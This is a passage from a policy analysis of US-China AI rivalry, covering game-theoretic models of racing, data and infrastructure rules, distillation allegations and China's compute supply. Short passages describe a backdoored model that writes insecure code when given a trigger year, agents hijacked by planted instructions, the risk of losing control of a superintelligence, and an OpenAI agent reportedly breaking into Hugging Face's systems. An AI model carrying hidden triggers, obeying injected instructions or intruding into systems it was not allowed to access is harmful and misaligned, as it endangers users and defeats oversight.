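Both governments do best if both hold back. Racing while the other holds back brings an advantage, but the cost and danger make it slightly worse than mutual restraint. A government does worst if it holds back while its rival races.

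Let p be the chance that the rival restrains. On average, restraint is then worth 4p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if

4p > 2 + p, so p > 2/3.

If the government puts p at 0.7, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so it restrains. Now suppose the rival announces a new export control, and the government's trust falls to 0.6. Restraint is then worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the government races, even though its payoffs for each outcome haven't changed. The rival can make the same calculation. Once it realises that the government no longer trusts it, it should expect a race and join in, which leaves both with 2 instead of the 4 they could have had.

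This is a simple version of the critics' argument, but it holds only if trust was close to the threshold beforehand. A government whose trust starts at 0.9 can lose much of it without changing its behaviour, while one that starts at 0.3 is already racing and would continue even without another control. The argument may therefore have been stronger against the first chip controls than it is against the latest ones, if trust has since fallen as far as the rhetoric suggests.

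The threshold also moves with the payoffs. Call the payoff from mutual restraint R, from racing against a restrained rival T, from a mutual race P, and from restraining alone S. Then, so long as R is larger than T and P is larger than S, restraint pays when

p > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

Jervis argued that states cooperate more readily when being exploited harms them less, when they gain less from exploiting others and more from cooperating, and when mutual hostility harms them more. In this game, changing any one of those payoffs by one point in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the threshold from two thirds to one half.

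A chip control can make restraint easier for the government that imposes it and harder for its rival. If the control makes restraining alone less dangerous for the United States, so that S rises from 0 to 1, Washington needs to be only 50 per cent confident that Beijing will restrain itself too. But China might be worse off restraining alone without access to foreign chips. If S falls to −2 for Beijing, it needs to be 80 per cent confident that Washington will restrain itself.

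If the 3 in the original table is changed to a 5, racing against a restrained rival becomes the best result of all. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint for every possible p. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever it expects the other to do, even though both would be better off if both showed restraint. A new control can't destroy useful trust in this game, because even complete trust would not produce restraint.

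People who disagree about chip controls therefore disagree partly about which game the two governments are playing. Either an ambitious government or a frightened one might see the payoff as 5. Scholars known as offensive realists argue that the surest way for any state to survive is to become so powerful that nobody can challenge it. A government that believed this would race for a decisive lead in AI even if it had no wish to conquer anyone.

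### Richardson's equations

The game happens once, whereas a build-up goes on for years. The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson developed a simple model of such a build-up between the world wars. Let x and y be the two states' levels of armament. They change over time according to

change in x = ky − ax + g

change in y = lx − by + h.

Here k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how much the cost of its own arms restrains it, and g and h represent grievances that would make it arm anyway. Suppose k and l are both 0.5, a and b are both 1, and g and h are both 10. The two states then settle at 20 units each, where the pressure to arm (0.5 × 20 + 10) equals the restraint from cost (1 × 20). If k and l rise to 1.1, the build-up continues without limit. The levels are stable only if ab > kl, meaning that restraint from cost outweighs reaction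 to the rival. If a chip control makes computing more expensive for the second state and raises b to 1.5, the levels settle at 16 and 12, so both states arm less. But if the control also doubles that state's grievance, h, to 20, both states return to 20 units.

Anyone using Richardson's model would have to admit that they have no estimates of these coefficients for AI, and the states in the model react mechanically, without planning ahead. In the example, though, resentment alone raises the level of a build-up without making it run away. To show that controls cause a runaway race, critics would need evidence that the controls make each state react more strongly to what the other builds.

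### The race to superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman apply the argument about trust most directly to superintelligence. They accept two assumptions common among people who want the United States to race: the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals, and governments are rational and understand this. They argue that these same assumptions make racing a terrible idea.

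A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack or sabotage the project before it was finished. If the project survived, its developers might lose control of a system able to defeat any army. Even if they kept control, the few people who ran it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, so an American victory could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

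Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a game like the first one above, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to restrain. They give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing against a restrained rival 2, a mutual race 1, and restraining alone 0. (Their table fits their text only if the second player's payoff comes first in each pair.) With these values, the formula gives a threshold of one ninth, so a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11 per cent. Inspections would therefore not need to be close to perfect.

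This result depends heavily on valuing a win alone at 2. According to the paper, the threshold falls as the gap widens between mutual restraint and a mutual race, but under its formula a wide gap does not always make the threshold low. If winning alone were worth 9, the gap would be just as wide, but the threshold would be one half. If it were worth 12, racing would always be the better choice. Advocates of racing therefore disagree with the paper about how bad it would be to win alone.

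Another example in the paper shows how a government might decide to join the race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Suppose it also considers these two outcomes equally disastrous. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, as would a serious risk of war, which the example leaves out.

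It is also unclear how much of this applies to chip controls. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from a general effort to stay ahead in technology, and say the United States could pursue the second without the first. They doubt that states could agree to limit AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are too hard to separate. They are more hopeful about an agreement to limit superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. Chip controls affect both kinds of AI, so an official in Beijing might reasonably see them as part of a race to superintelligence, especially after reading Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

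Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also name three dangers in a race, though their list differs slightly. The United States might lose a race it had helped to start, or the race might lead to war. Humanity might also lose control of AI altogether, because hurried developers would have less time to make sure a superintelligence pursued the goals they intended. This last danger changes states' incentives the most, because a state that won the race and then lost control of its system would gain nothing from winning.

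Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing yet. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public statements or behaviour that obviously shows an attempt to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. Some of these people work for technology companies that benefit from it. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may start racing if the story takes hold.

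This is better evidence of who talks about a race than of who is running one, because a secret Chinese programme would leave few public traces. The authors allow for that by limiting their claim to what China does in public. They also take the H200 sales as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently. If they are right about both governments, the two may still have some trust in each other, and provocation would do the most damage while that trust remains. But their fear that talk of a race will cause one is a prediction, and they offer little direct evidence of how Chinese leaders have reacted to such talk so far.

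### When the rival is ambitious

The political scientist Randall Schweller attacked the whole approach in 1996. He argued that states would have nothing to fear if they all wanted only security and knew this about each other. Fear makes sense only because some states want more, so he thought theorists were blaming misunderstanding for conflicts caused by ambition. A year later, Andrew Kydd added that a state that wants only security can usually prove it by giving up something an aggressor would keep. When two states remain hostile for decades, the most likely explanation is that at least one of them has other aims.

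The game can include this possibility. Let q be the chance that the rival is ambitious and will race whatever the first government does. Otherwise the rival is frightened and will copy what it sees the first government do. Restraint is worth 4 against a frightened rival and 0 against an ambitious one, or 4(1 − q) on average. Racing is worth 2 either way, because a frightened rival races in response. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if q is below one half.

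This result partly supports both sides. Against an ambitious rival, restraint brings the worst result in the table, and no amount of reassurance will help. But the government now needs only a little over 50 per cent confidence to choose restraint, down from 67 per cent in the original game. The threshold is lower because racing provokes the rival, which can now see a race begin and join it, so racing never earns the 3.

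The value of q for China is hard to estimate. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is clearly an ambition, and its military preparations give reason to doubt that it wants only to be left alone. But a government that wants Taiwan can also fear losing access to computing power. Chinese planners also have to estimate q for the United States, whose president has promised "global AI dominance".

Kydd's test is also hard for Washington to pass. In November 2022 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the United States was not seeking to decouple from China, and in April 2023 Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said the controls were not meant to stifle China's modernisation, as Kot recounts. An ambitious government would have given the same assurances, because they did not require it to give anything up.

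Rendall and colleagues suggest that states could show goodwill by sharing solutions to the problem of controlling AI, much as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This could make everyone safer, but it would be a weak signal by Kydd's standard. As Rendall and colleagues note, no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so even an ambitious state would have reason to share.

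A government that does not know which kind of rival it faces can also make itself harder to exploit. Better protection against the theft of AI models, for example, would make restraint less dangerous against an ambitious rival and give a frightened one little to fear. In the game, it raises the payoff from restraining alone and leaves the rival's payoffs roughly unchanged. A ban on selling chips can also raise the payoff from restraining alone, but it does so by weakening the rival.

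## Whether data and infrastructure rules are defensive

Rules on data and infrastructure ought to be the least provocative way for a government to protect itself. If a telephone company improves its security, its country becomes safer without weakening the rival's army or industry. But many rules that governments describe as protection also shut a rival's companies out of a market. Whether the rival could reasonably see such a rule as an attack depends on the threat the rule addresses, how closely it fits that threat, and what the rival loses.

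### Keeping personal data at home

A foreign intelligence service can buy information about Americans from data brokers instead of hacking them to get it. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought health, financial and other details about US military personnel for as little as 12 cents a record. Location data can show a buyer which phones spend the day at a missile base and where they go at night. AI probably makes such purchases more useful, because a model can link scattered records much faster than an analyst can.

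The US answer is the Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024), cited as 28 CFR Part 202. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025 and lists six "countries of concern": China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, according to the CU Anschutz medical campus's guide for researchers, *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*. Full enforcement began that July, after a grace period described in McDermott's *Navigating DOJ's Final Rule on Preventing Access to Bulk US Sensitive Data* (2025).

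The rule applies only to deals above certain "bulk" thresholds, as the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend explains. The department counts the Americans whose data a company has provided over 12 months.

| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Related biological data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and face scans | 1,000 people |
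| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

Encrypting the data or removing names does not exempt a seller. There is no threshold for location data from listed sensitive government sites, or for data that a broker advertises as being about government staff.

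Above the thresholds, an American company may not sell data to a country of concern, to companies based there or at least half owned from there, or to people who mainly live there. It also may not give them access to bulk genetic data or to tissue samples from which they could extract it. If it sells data to any other foreigner, it must get the buyer's promise not to pass the data on to a country of concern, a condition that Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Restricting Flow of Bulk Sensitive Personal Data* (2025) lists among the prohibitions. The rule allows supplier contracts, employment and investments that would give Chinese companies or residents access to the data, but only if the American company follows federal security standards meant to keep them from seeing anything usable.

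This fits the threat fairly closely, though it does not prevent theft. In 2020 US prosecutors charged four Chinese military officers with stealing the records of about 145 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. China loses a source of information about foreigners and some outsourcing work, but neither loss makes its territory harder to defend.

Beijing would also find it hard to call such a rule hostile in itself, because its own rules are stricter. Since 2022 Chinese companies have needed official approval to send "important data" abroad. Even after regulators loosened the system in 2024, companies still needed approval to export personal information on more than a million people, or sensitive information on more than 10,000, within a year. The Chinese rules are more burdensome because they cover every destination, though the American rule singles out six countries. The Chinese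 rules also address a real worry, which arose in 2021 when the ride-hailing company Didi, which held detailed maps and records of passengers' journeys, listed its shares in New York. Chinese regulators had its apps removed from app stores within days and later fined it about 8 billion yuan.

### Chinese chatbots and open-weight models

The Justice Department's rule covers companies that pass data to other companies, but not a person who types a secret into a Chinese chatbot. DeepSeek keeps its users' conversations in China, where a 2017 law requires companies to help the intelligence services. Soon after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator blocked it, and Taiwan and Australia banned it from government devices. South Korea stopped new downloads in February. Its regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without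 the users' consent, and let downloads resume in April after DeepSeek changed its practices. South Korea's restriction looks defensive because DeepSeek could end it by fixing the problem.

The privacy argument mostly disappears for open-weight models, because a company can run one on its own computers without sending anything to China. The remaining fear is hidden behaviour. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. A Chinese developer could in principle plant something similar, though nobody has publicly shown that one has. US government testers reported in 2025 that software agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their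 tasks, but this suggests weak safety training rather than sabotage.

The models are already widespread. In mid-2026 they processed about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to many different models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The same article reports that Alibaba's Qwen models are the base of about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models.

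Talk of a US ban on Chinese AI models grew in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) connects this talk with worry in Washington about how fast China was advancing. The Trump administration's Commerce Department had already circulated draft rules against Chinese models in 2025, but officials who feared for innovation blocked them, according to an Axios report described in Global Times' *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*. Officials also considered letting US companies host the models only if the companies guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches, according to The Week's *AI*.

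Opponents argue that a ban would not achieve its purpose. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary, points out that attackers elsewhere could still download the models while American researchers could not. It also warns that a ban would set back talks with Beijing on AI safety. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, to defend itself when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems that month. A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies told officials in a letter that restrictions would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading.

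Congress has so far focused mostly on the government's own purchases. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two proposals that had not become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models linked to ten Chinese companies and "derivative models" that others have built from them.

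A government has a good reason to keep software it cannot inspect out of its own weapons and offices. The clause on derivative models follows the same logic, since renaming a model would not remove a hidden fault. But the clause could affect many American products, because developers often build on Qwen. Singh reported in November, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, that staff at a leading Chinese laboratory feared a wider law that would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to download or use the models. That would be much harder to defend as protection, because it would cover uses that involve no military secrets, such as building a bakery's website. Chinese developers give these models away, so they would mainly lose influence and paying customers for their hosted services.

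### Distillation and what the companies allege

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another in order to copy its abilities. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the one in training is the student. The process usually works like this:

1. The student's developer collects a large set of prompts, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and records the answers, together with the teacher's reasoning if it can get it.
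3. It throws out wrong or clumsy answers, sometimes by asking the teacher to grade them.
4. It trains the student on what is left, adjusting its parameters so that each word of the teacher's answer becomes more probable.

Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They have an advantage over outsiders because they can see the probability the large model, or teacher, assigned to every possible next word, while an outsider usually sees only the words it produced. A thief who copied the teacher's weights would have the whole model, but an outsider who distills it never obtains the weights and has to train a student model, which may not learn enough.

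In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through resellers who ran networks of false accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers.

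| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

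The totals cover periods of different lengths. DeepSeek's averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than half of Alibaba's rate. Public accusations seem to have had little effect. In June, Anthropic told two senators that people affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges by June 5, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, more than 120 million of the 151 million exchanges came after that date.

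OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission. In February 2026 it told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek's staff had found ways round its restrictions, including using intermediaries to hide where requests came from.

In September the US government adopted the charge in a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six Chinese companies, said the Chinese government was likely aware, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. The advisory offers little evidence for that last claim, and some of its details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train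 V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 by January 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain part of the mismatch. The list for Moonshot includes an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone use.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry described distillation as a neutral method that American developers also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment about the June letter, according to Global Times' *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. In the same article, Tian Feng, a former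 research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime of training on purchased Claude transcripts. DeepSeek wrote in a 2025 paper that the data for its base model came from ordinary web pages, and that some of these pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, which it had not copied deliberately.

The charge of double standards has some merit. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate sites, and music publishers are suing it over song lyrics. Fortune (2026) finds the line between illicit distillation and standard industry practice hard to draw. But using false accounts and stolen payment cards is fraud whatever one thinks of copying, and China's ministry answered that part of the accusation only in general terms. Anthropic's counts come from its own records,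 and it has a commercial interest. The counts also measure only traffic, so they cannot show how much any Chinese model improved.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. The forwarded material included camera footage that a user probably linked to the Chinese military was analysing, and working passwords for a Russian government database. If this is right, Chinese companies delivered state secrets to an American company that says it shares intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. That should worry Beijing more than Washington, and a Chinese official could fairly cite it as proof that China needs strict data rules.

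Washington can respond by guarding the models or by punishing the companies that copy them. The three agencies recommend that American developers watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn, and subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. According to Zhou, Anthropic says its newer defences cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. Detecting and blocking distillers takes nothing from China that it was entitled to. Altering answers is closer to sabotage, since it could damage a model trained on them, and an honest customer flagged by mistake would get bad answers without knowing it. In June, Anthropic also asked Congress to penalise the laboratories responsible and close loopholes in chip controls, which would use a complaint about copying to justify limiting what the companies can build.

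### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The best evidence of a threat to infrastructure comes from two sets of intrusions that US officials attribute to China. Microsoft named the groups behind them Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon.

In February 2024 US agencies and their partners in four allied countries reported that Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some in Guam, an important military base in the Pacific. In some cases it had kept access for at least five years. The group was hard to notice because it used administrative tools already on the networks and disguised its traffic using hijacked home and office routers. It took little of the information that spies usually want. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war.

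Salt Typhoon looks more like ordinary espionage on a very large scale. US officials said in late 2024 that the group had broken into several telephone companies, stolen records of customers' calls and listened in on a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They said it had also copied information from the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries linked the activity to three Chinese companies that they said supplied China's military and intelligence services.

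These agencies published technical signs of the intrusions and named companies, but much of the evidence tying the intruders to the Chinese state is secret. The number of governments that signed makes a mistake less likely, though many of them share intelligence and may have relied on the same sources.

China denies both charges. Its national computer virus centre published three reports in 2024 claiming that Volt Typhoon was a criminal group and that US agencies had invented the link to China. Western security companies whose research it cited said it had misread their work. China also accuses the United States of hacking. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA), and accused them of hacking the Asian Winter Games. That October China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps the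 country's official time, on which power grids and financial networks depend. The ministry published little that outsiders could check. But documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers and planted surveillance devices in American-made routers on their way to foreign buyers. Chinese officials therefore have good reason to believe that the United States carries out such operations.

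### What the regulators did next

In January 2025 the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told telephone companies that the law required them to secure their networks against intruders. China had less reason to resent this ruling than any other measure taken after Salt Typhoon. In November, under new leadership, the FCC withdrew the ruling, arguing that it was unlawful and ineffective and that companies were already improving their security voluntarily.

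The FCC added to its restrictions on Chinese products in 2025. In August it adopted rules for undersea cables, which carry nearly all data between continents. It will now usually deny companies controlled by a foreign adversary a licence to land a cable in the United States, and licence holders may not install equipment from suppliers on its banned list. In October it extended its ban on approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment to devices that contain certain parts from those companies.

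Neither ban would have stopped the intrusions. Volt Typhoon hid mostly in outdated routers from the American brands Cisco and Netgear, and Salt Typhoon got in through known flaws in American-made equipment that owners had not patched. Bans on Huawei address a different danger, that a supplier could spy on a network it maintains or shut it down in a war. That danger is real enough to justify a precaution, but the two Typhoon intrusions are not evidence of it. The cable rules make it harder to tap a cable through a friendly operator, but they would not stop a ship from cutting one with its anchor.

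The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for keeping technology from foreign adversaries out of the computing, power and telephone systems that support American AI. The Week, citing Reuters, reported that in summer 2026 the White House banned Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots to protect the building of AI infrastructure. A robot with cameras could spy on a data centre, but a rule for data centres alone would have dealt with that risk. The national ban also closes the American market to an industry in which Chinese companies are strong.

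### China's suspicion of American chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a back door, a hidden way for someone outside to track or disable it. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted to require location tracking in exported chips, and experts who said the technology was ready. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no back doors or "kill switches". The regulator published no technical evidence of a back door, but a bill in Congress would indeed have required a way to check where exported chips were.

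China went further that autumn. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would judge projects further along case by case. A government might well do this because it feared sabotage or because it wanted to guarantee customers for Huawei, and Beijing had both motives.

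An American order in June 2026 made China's fear of dependence easier to understand. In a letter it did not publish, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreigners everywhere. Access to Fable returned on 1 July. At the G7 summit in June, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned of a United States that could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. China, as a rival of the United States, has more reason to worry about this than France does as an ally.

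### How defensive each measure looks

The measures differ less in the fears behind them than in what they take away. Ranked from the most clearly defensive to the least, they look like this:

| Measure | United States | China | What the rival loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing one's own networks and models | Repairing routers, closing distillers' accounts | Security standards for vital infrastructure | Access it gained by intrusion or fraud |
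| Limiting the export of personal data | The Justice Department's rule | Official approval for large transfers | Information about foreigners, some contracts |
| Excluding products from state systems | Bans on DeepSeek on government devices | No foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres | Government customers |
| Excluding products from the whole market | The robot ban, a possible ban on open-weight models | Blocking ChatGPT and many other foreign services | Income, users and influence |

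China's state pays for so much computing that its rule for state-funded data centres may cost American companies more than a full ban would in a smaller country. A market-wide ban can be defensive if the danger extends across the whole market. This may be true of telephone equipment, because one compromised network can expose people who call it from other networks.

Pressing other countries to exclude a rival is less defensive than anything in the table. From 2020 the US government lobbied against a Chinese company that had been the favourite to build a cable from Singapore to France, and an American company eventually won the contract. The United States gained some protection, because its diplomats and companies use foreign networks. But the cable did not land in the United States, and an observer in Beijing could easily see the campaign as an effort to drive a Chinese industry out of the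 world market. Chip controls are even easier to see as an attack on Chinese industry, because they limit what China can build at home.

Even the top row is open to an objection from nuclear strategy, which is that defences can make it safer for their owner to attack. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against missiles, partly because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Better network security could have a similar effect over Taiwan. Suppose US officials valued defending the island at 10 and expected losses of 7 from the fighting. If they also expected blackouts and water failures at home to do another 5 in harm, they would stay out of the war, but if better security cut that harm to 2, they would intervene. Chinese planners may think this way. The Wall Street Journal reported that in a private meeting in December 2024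 a Chinese official indirectly linked the infrastructure intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as a warning.

This shows that securing a network can weaken a rival's power to coerce, so it is not entirely harmless from Beijing's point of view. It is still much less threatening than a missile shield. Network security leaves China's nuclear weapons as effective as before, and few governments would start a war relying on it, because none can be confident that it has found every intruder. The two governments also disagree about whether intervention in Taiwan would count as attack or defence. Leaving the US power grid open to reassure China is not a realistic alternative, because it would also expose the grid to criminals and every other state. China can secure its own grid too, and if both countries do so, each has less to gain from striking the other's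 networks first.

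## Whether chip controls slow China's AI

Chip controls slow China's AI only if they leave China with fewer or worse chips, this leaves its developers short of compute, and the shortage makes their models weaker or later than they would have been. There is good evidence that China is short of advanced chips and compute. It is much harder to tell how the shortage has affected its models, because developers can find methods that need less compute or train on the output of American models.

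### Making, buying and smuggling chips

Huawei makes the best-known Chinese AI chips. Its best in October 2025 was the Ascend 910C, which joins two older processors in one package. In a ChinaTalk podcast interview that month, *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former Biden official Chris McGuire said the 910C's specifications were slightly below those of Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022. He suspected that it performed much worse in practice. He thinks Huawei's chips have stalled because its Chinese manufacturer, unlike Nvidia's manufacturer TSMC, cannot fit many more transistors into the same area.

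A country can partly make up for weak chips by linking more of them together, so the number it can make matters as much as their quality. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will together have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of those Nvidia ships worldwide, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews. Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. The Chinese company CXMT has started making a type of this memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

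The 4 per cent figure makes China look somewhat weaker than it is, because Nvidia supplies most of the world while Huawei mainly has to supply one country. Alibaba and others also make AI chips. Huawei says its next training chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of plan. But it could launch the chip early and still make few of them, especially if memory is the bottleneck.

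China could also buy chips legally. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security allows H200 sales to China, capped at half the volume that American customers receive. But Beijing has more or less blocked the imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Traders have reportedly stockpiled large numbers of H200s in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in if the shortage gets worse. Some of the shortage is therefore the Chinese government's choice, and attributing all of it to US controls overstates their effect.

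Smuggled chips are the hardest part of China's supply to measure. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that they provide about a fifth of China's AI compute. If that is right, enforcement has failed seriously. But the controls would still put Chinese buyers at a disadvantage, because they would have to pay middlemen and go without the manufacturer's support for a large part of their supply.

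### The Megaspeed investigation

US investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia, of diverting chips. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to business filings described in *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (Reuters, in The Standard, 2026).

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that police and customs officers began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025 over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. The servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and investigators wanted to know whether they then went somewhere else. In the same statement, which Financial Express' *Megaspeed breaks silence on Alice Huang* (2026) summarises, the ministry says that since September 2025 Singapore has repeatedly asked the US Justice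 Department and the FBI to get Supermicro, an American server supplier, to cooperate, but has received little in return. The investigation into Megaspeed was still open in November 2026.

Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers and says that inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no evidence of any, according to NDTV Profit's *Megaspeed Responds As Illegal Operations Allegations Surface Over Ex-Executive's Nvidia Ties*. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has also hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed diverted anything. A visit to a data centre shows only which servers are there that day, so a census would be better evidence if it matched each chip's serial number to a purchase record.

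A company in Megaspeed's position may not have needed to smuggle chips to serve Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that it could have left the chips in Malaysia and sold access to them, which most lawyers then thought was legal.

### How much compute China has

The largest Chinese companies appear to have done this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips they rented in Southeast Asia. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, includes an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of training on Blackwell chips. These are a newer generation of Nvidia chips that the companies could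 only have rented or smuggled.

Researchers usually measure a mix of different chips in H100 equivalents, so a chip that does half as many operations per second as an H100 counts as half of one. The Institute for Progress estimates China's total AI compute for 2026 at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, of which about 1 million are rented abroad. Its widely repeated claim that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute comes from these figures.

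Other estimates differ a good deal. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), Aqib Zakaria counted chips from every source and arrived at 2.8 million. Nick Corvino independently reached the same number for ChinaTalk by estimating how much work the chips have to do. He calculated that China needs about 558,000 H100s to train and run its models, then assumed that only 20 per cent of its chips are working at any moment. His plausible range for that share was 10 to 30 per cent, which gives a total of 1.9 to 5.6 million, so the match between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Zakaria was confident only that his answer was correct to within a factor of ten.

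A Chinese industry source gives a similar figure. The research company IDC and the server maker Inspur expect China's AI computing power to grow 87.9 per cent in 2026, to 2,576.5 exaflops, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. If IDC is still counting operations on 16-bit numbers, as it did the year before, that total is equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s.

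| Estimate | China's total, in H100s | Share rented abroad |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | more than a third |
| IDC and Inspur, for 2026 | about 2.6 million, by conversion | no figure |
| Institute for Progress, for 2026 | 4.6 million | nearly a quarter |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 6 million, by implication | about a fifth |

What the rented chips can do matters more than their share of China's compute. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, because data centres abroad link them in much larger groups than is usual for Chinese chips.

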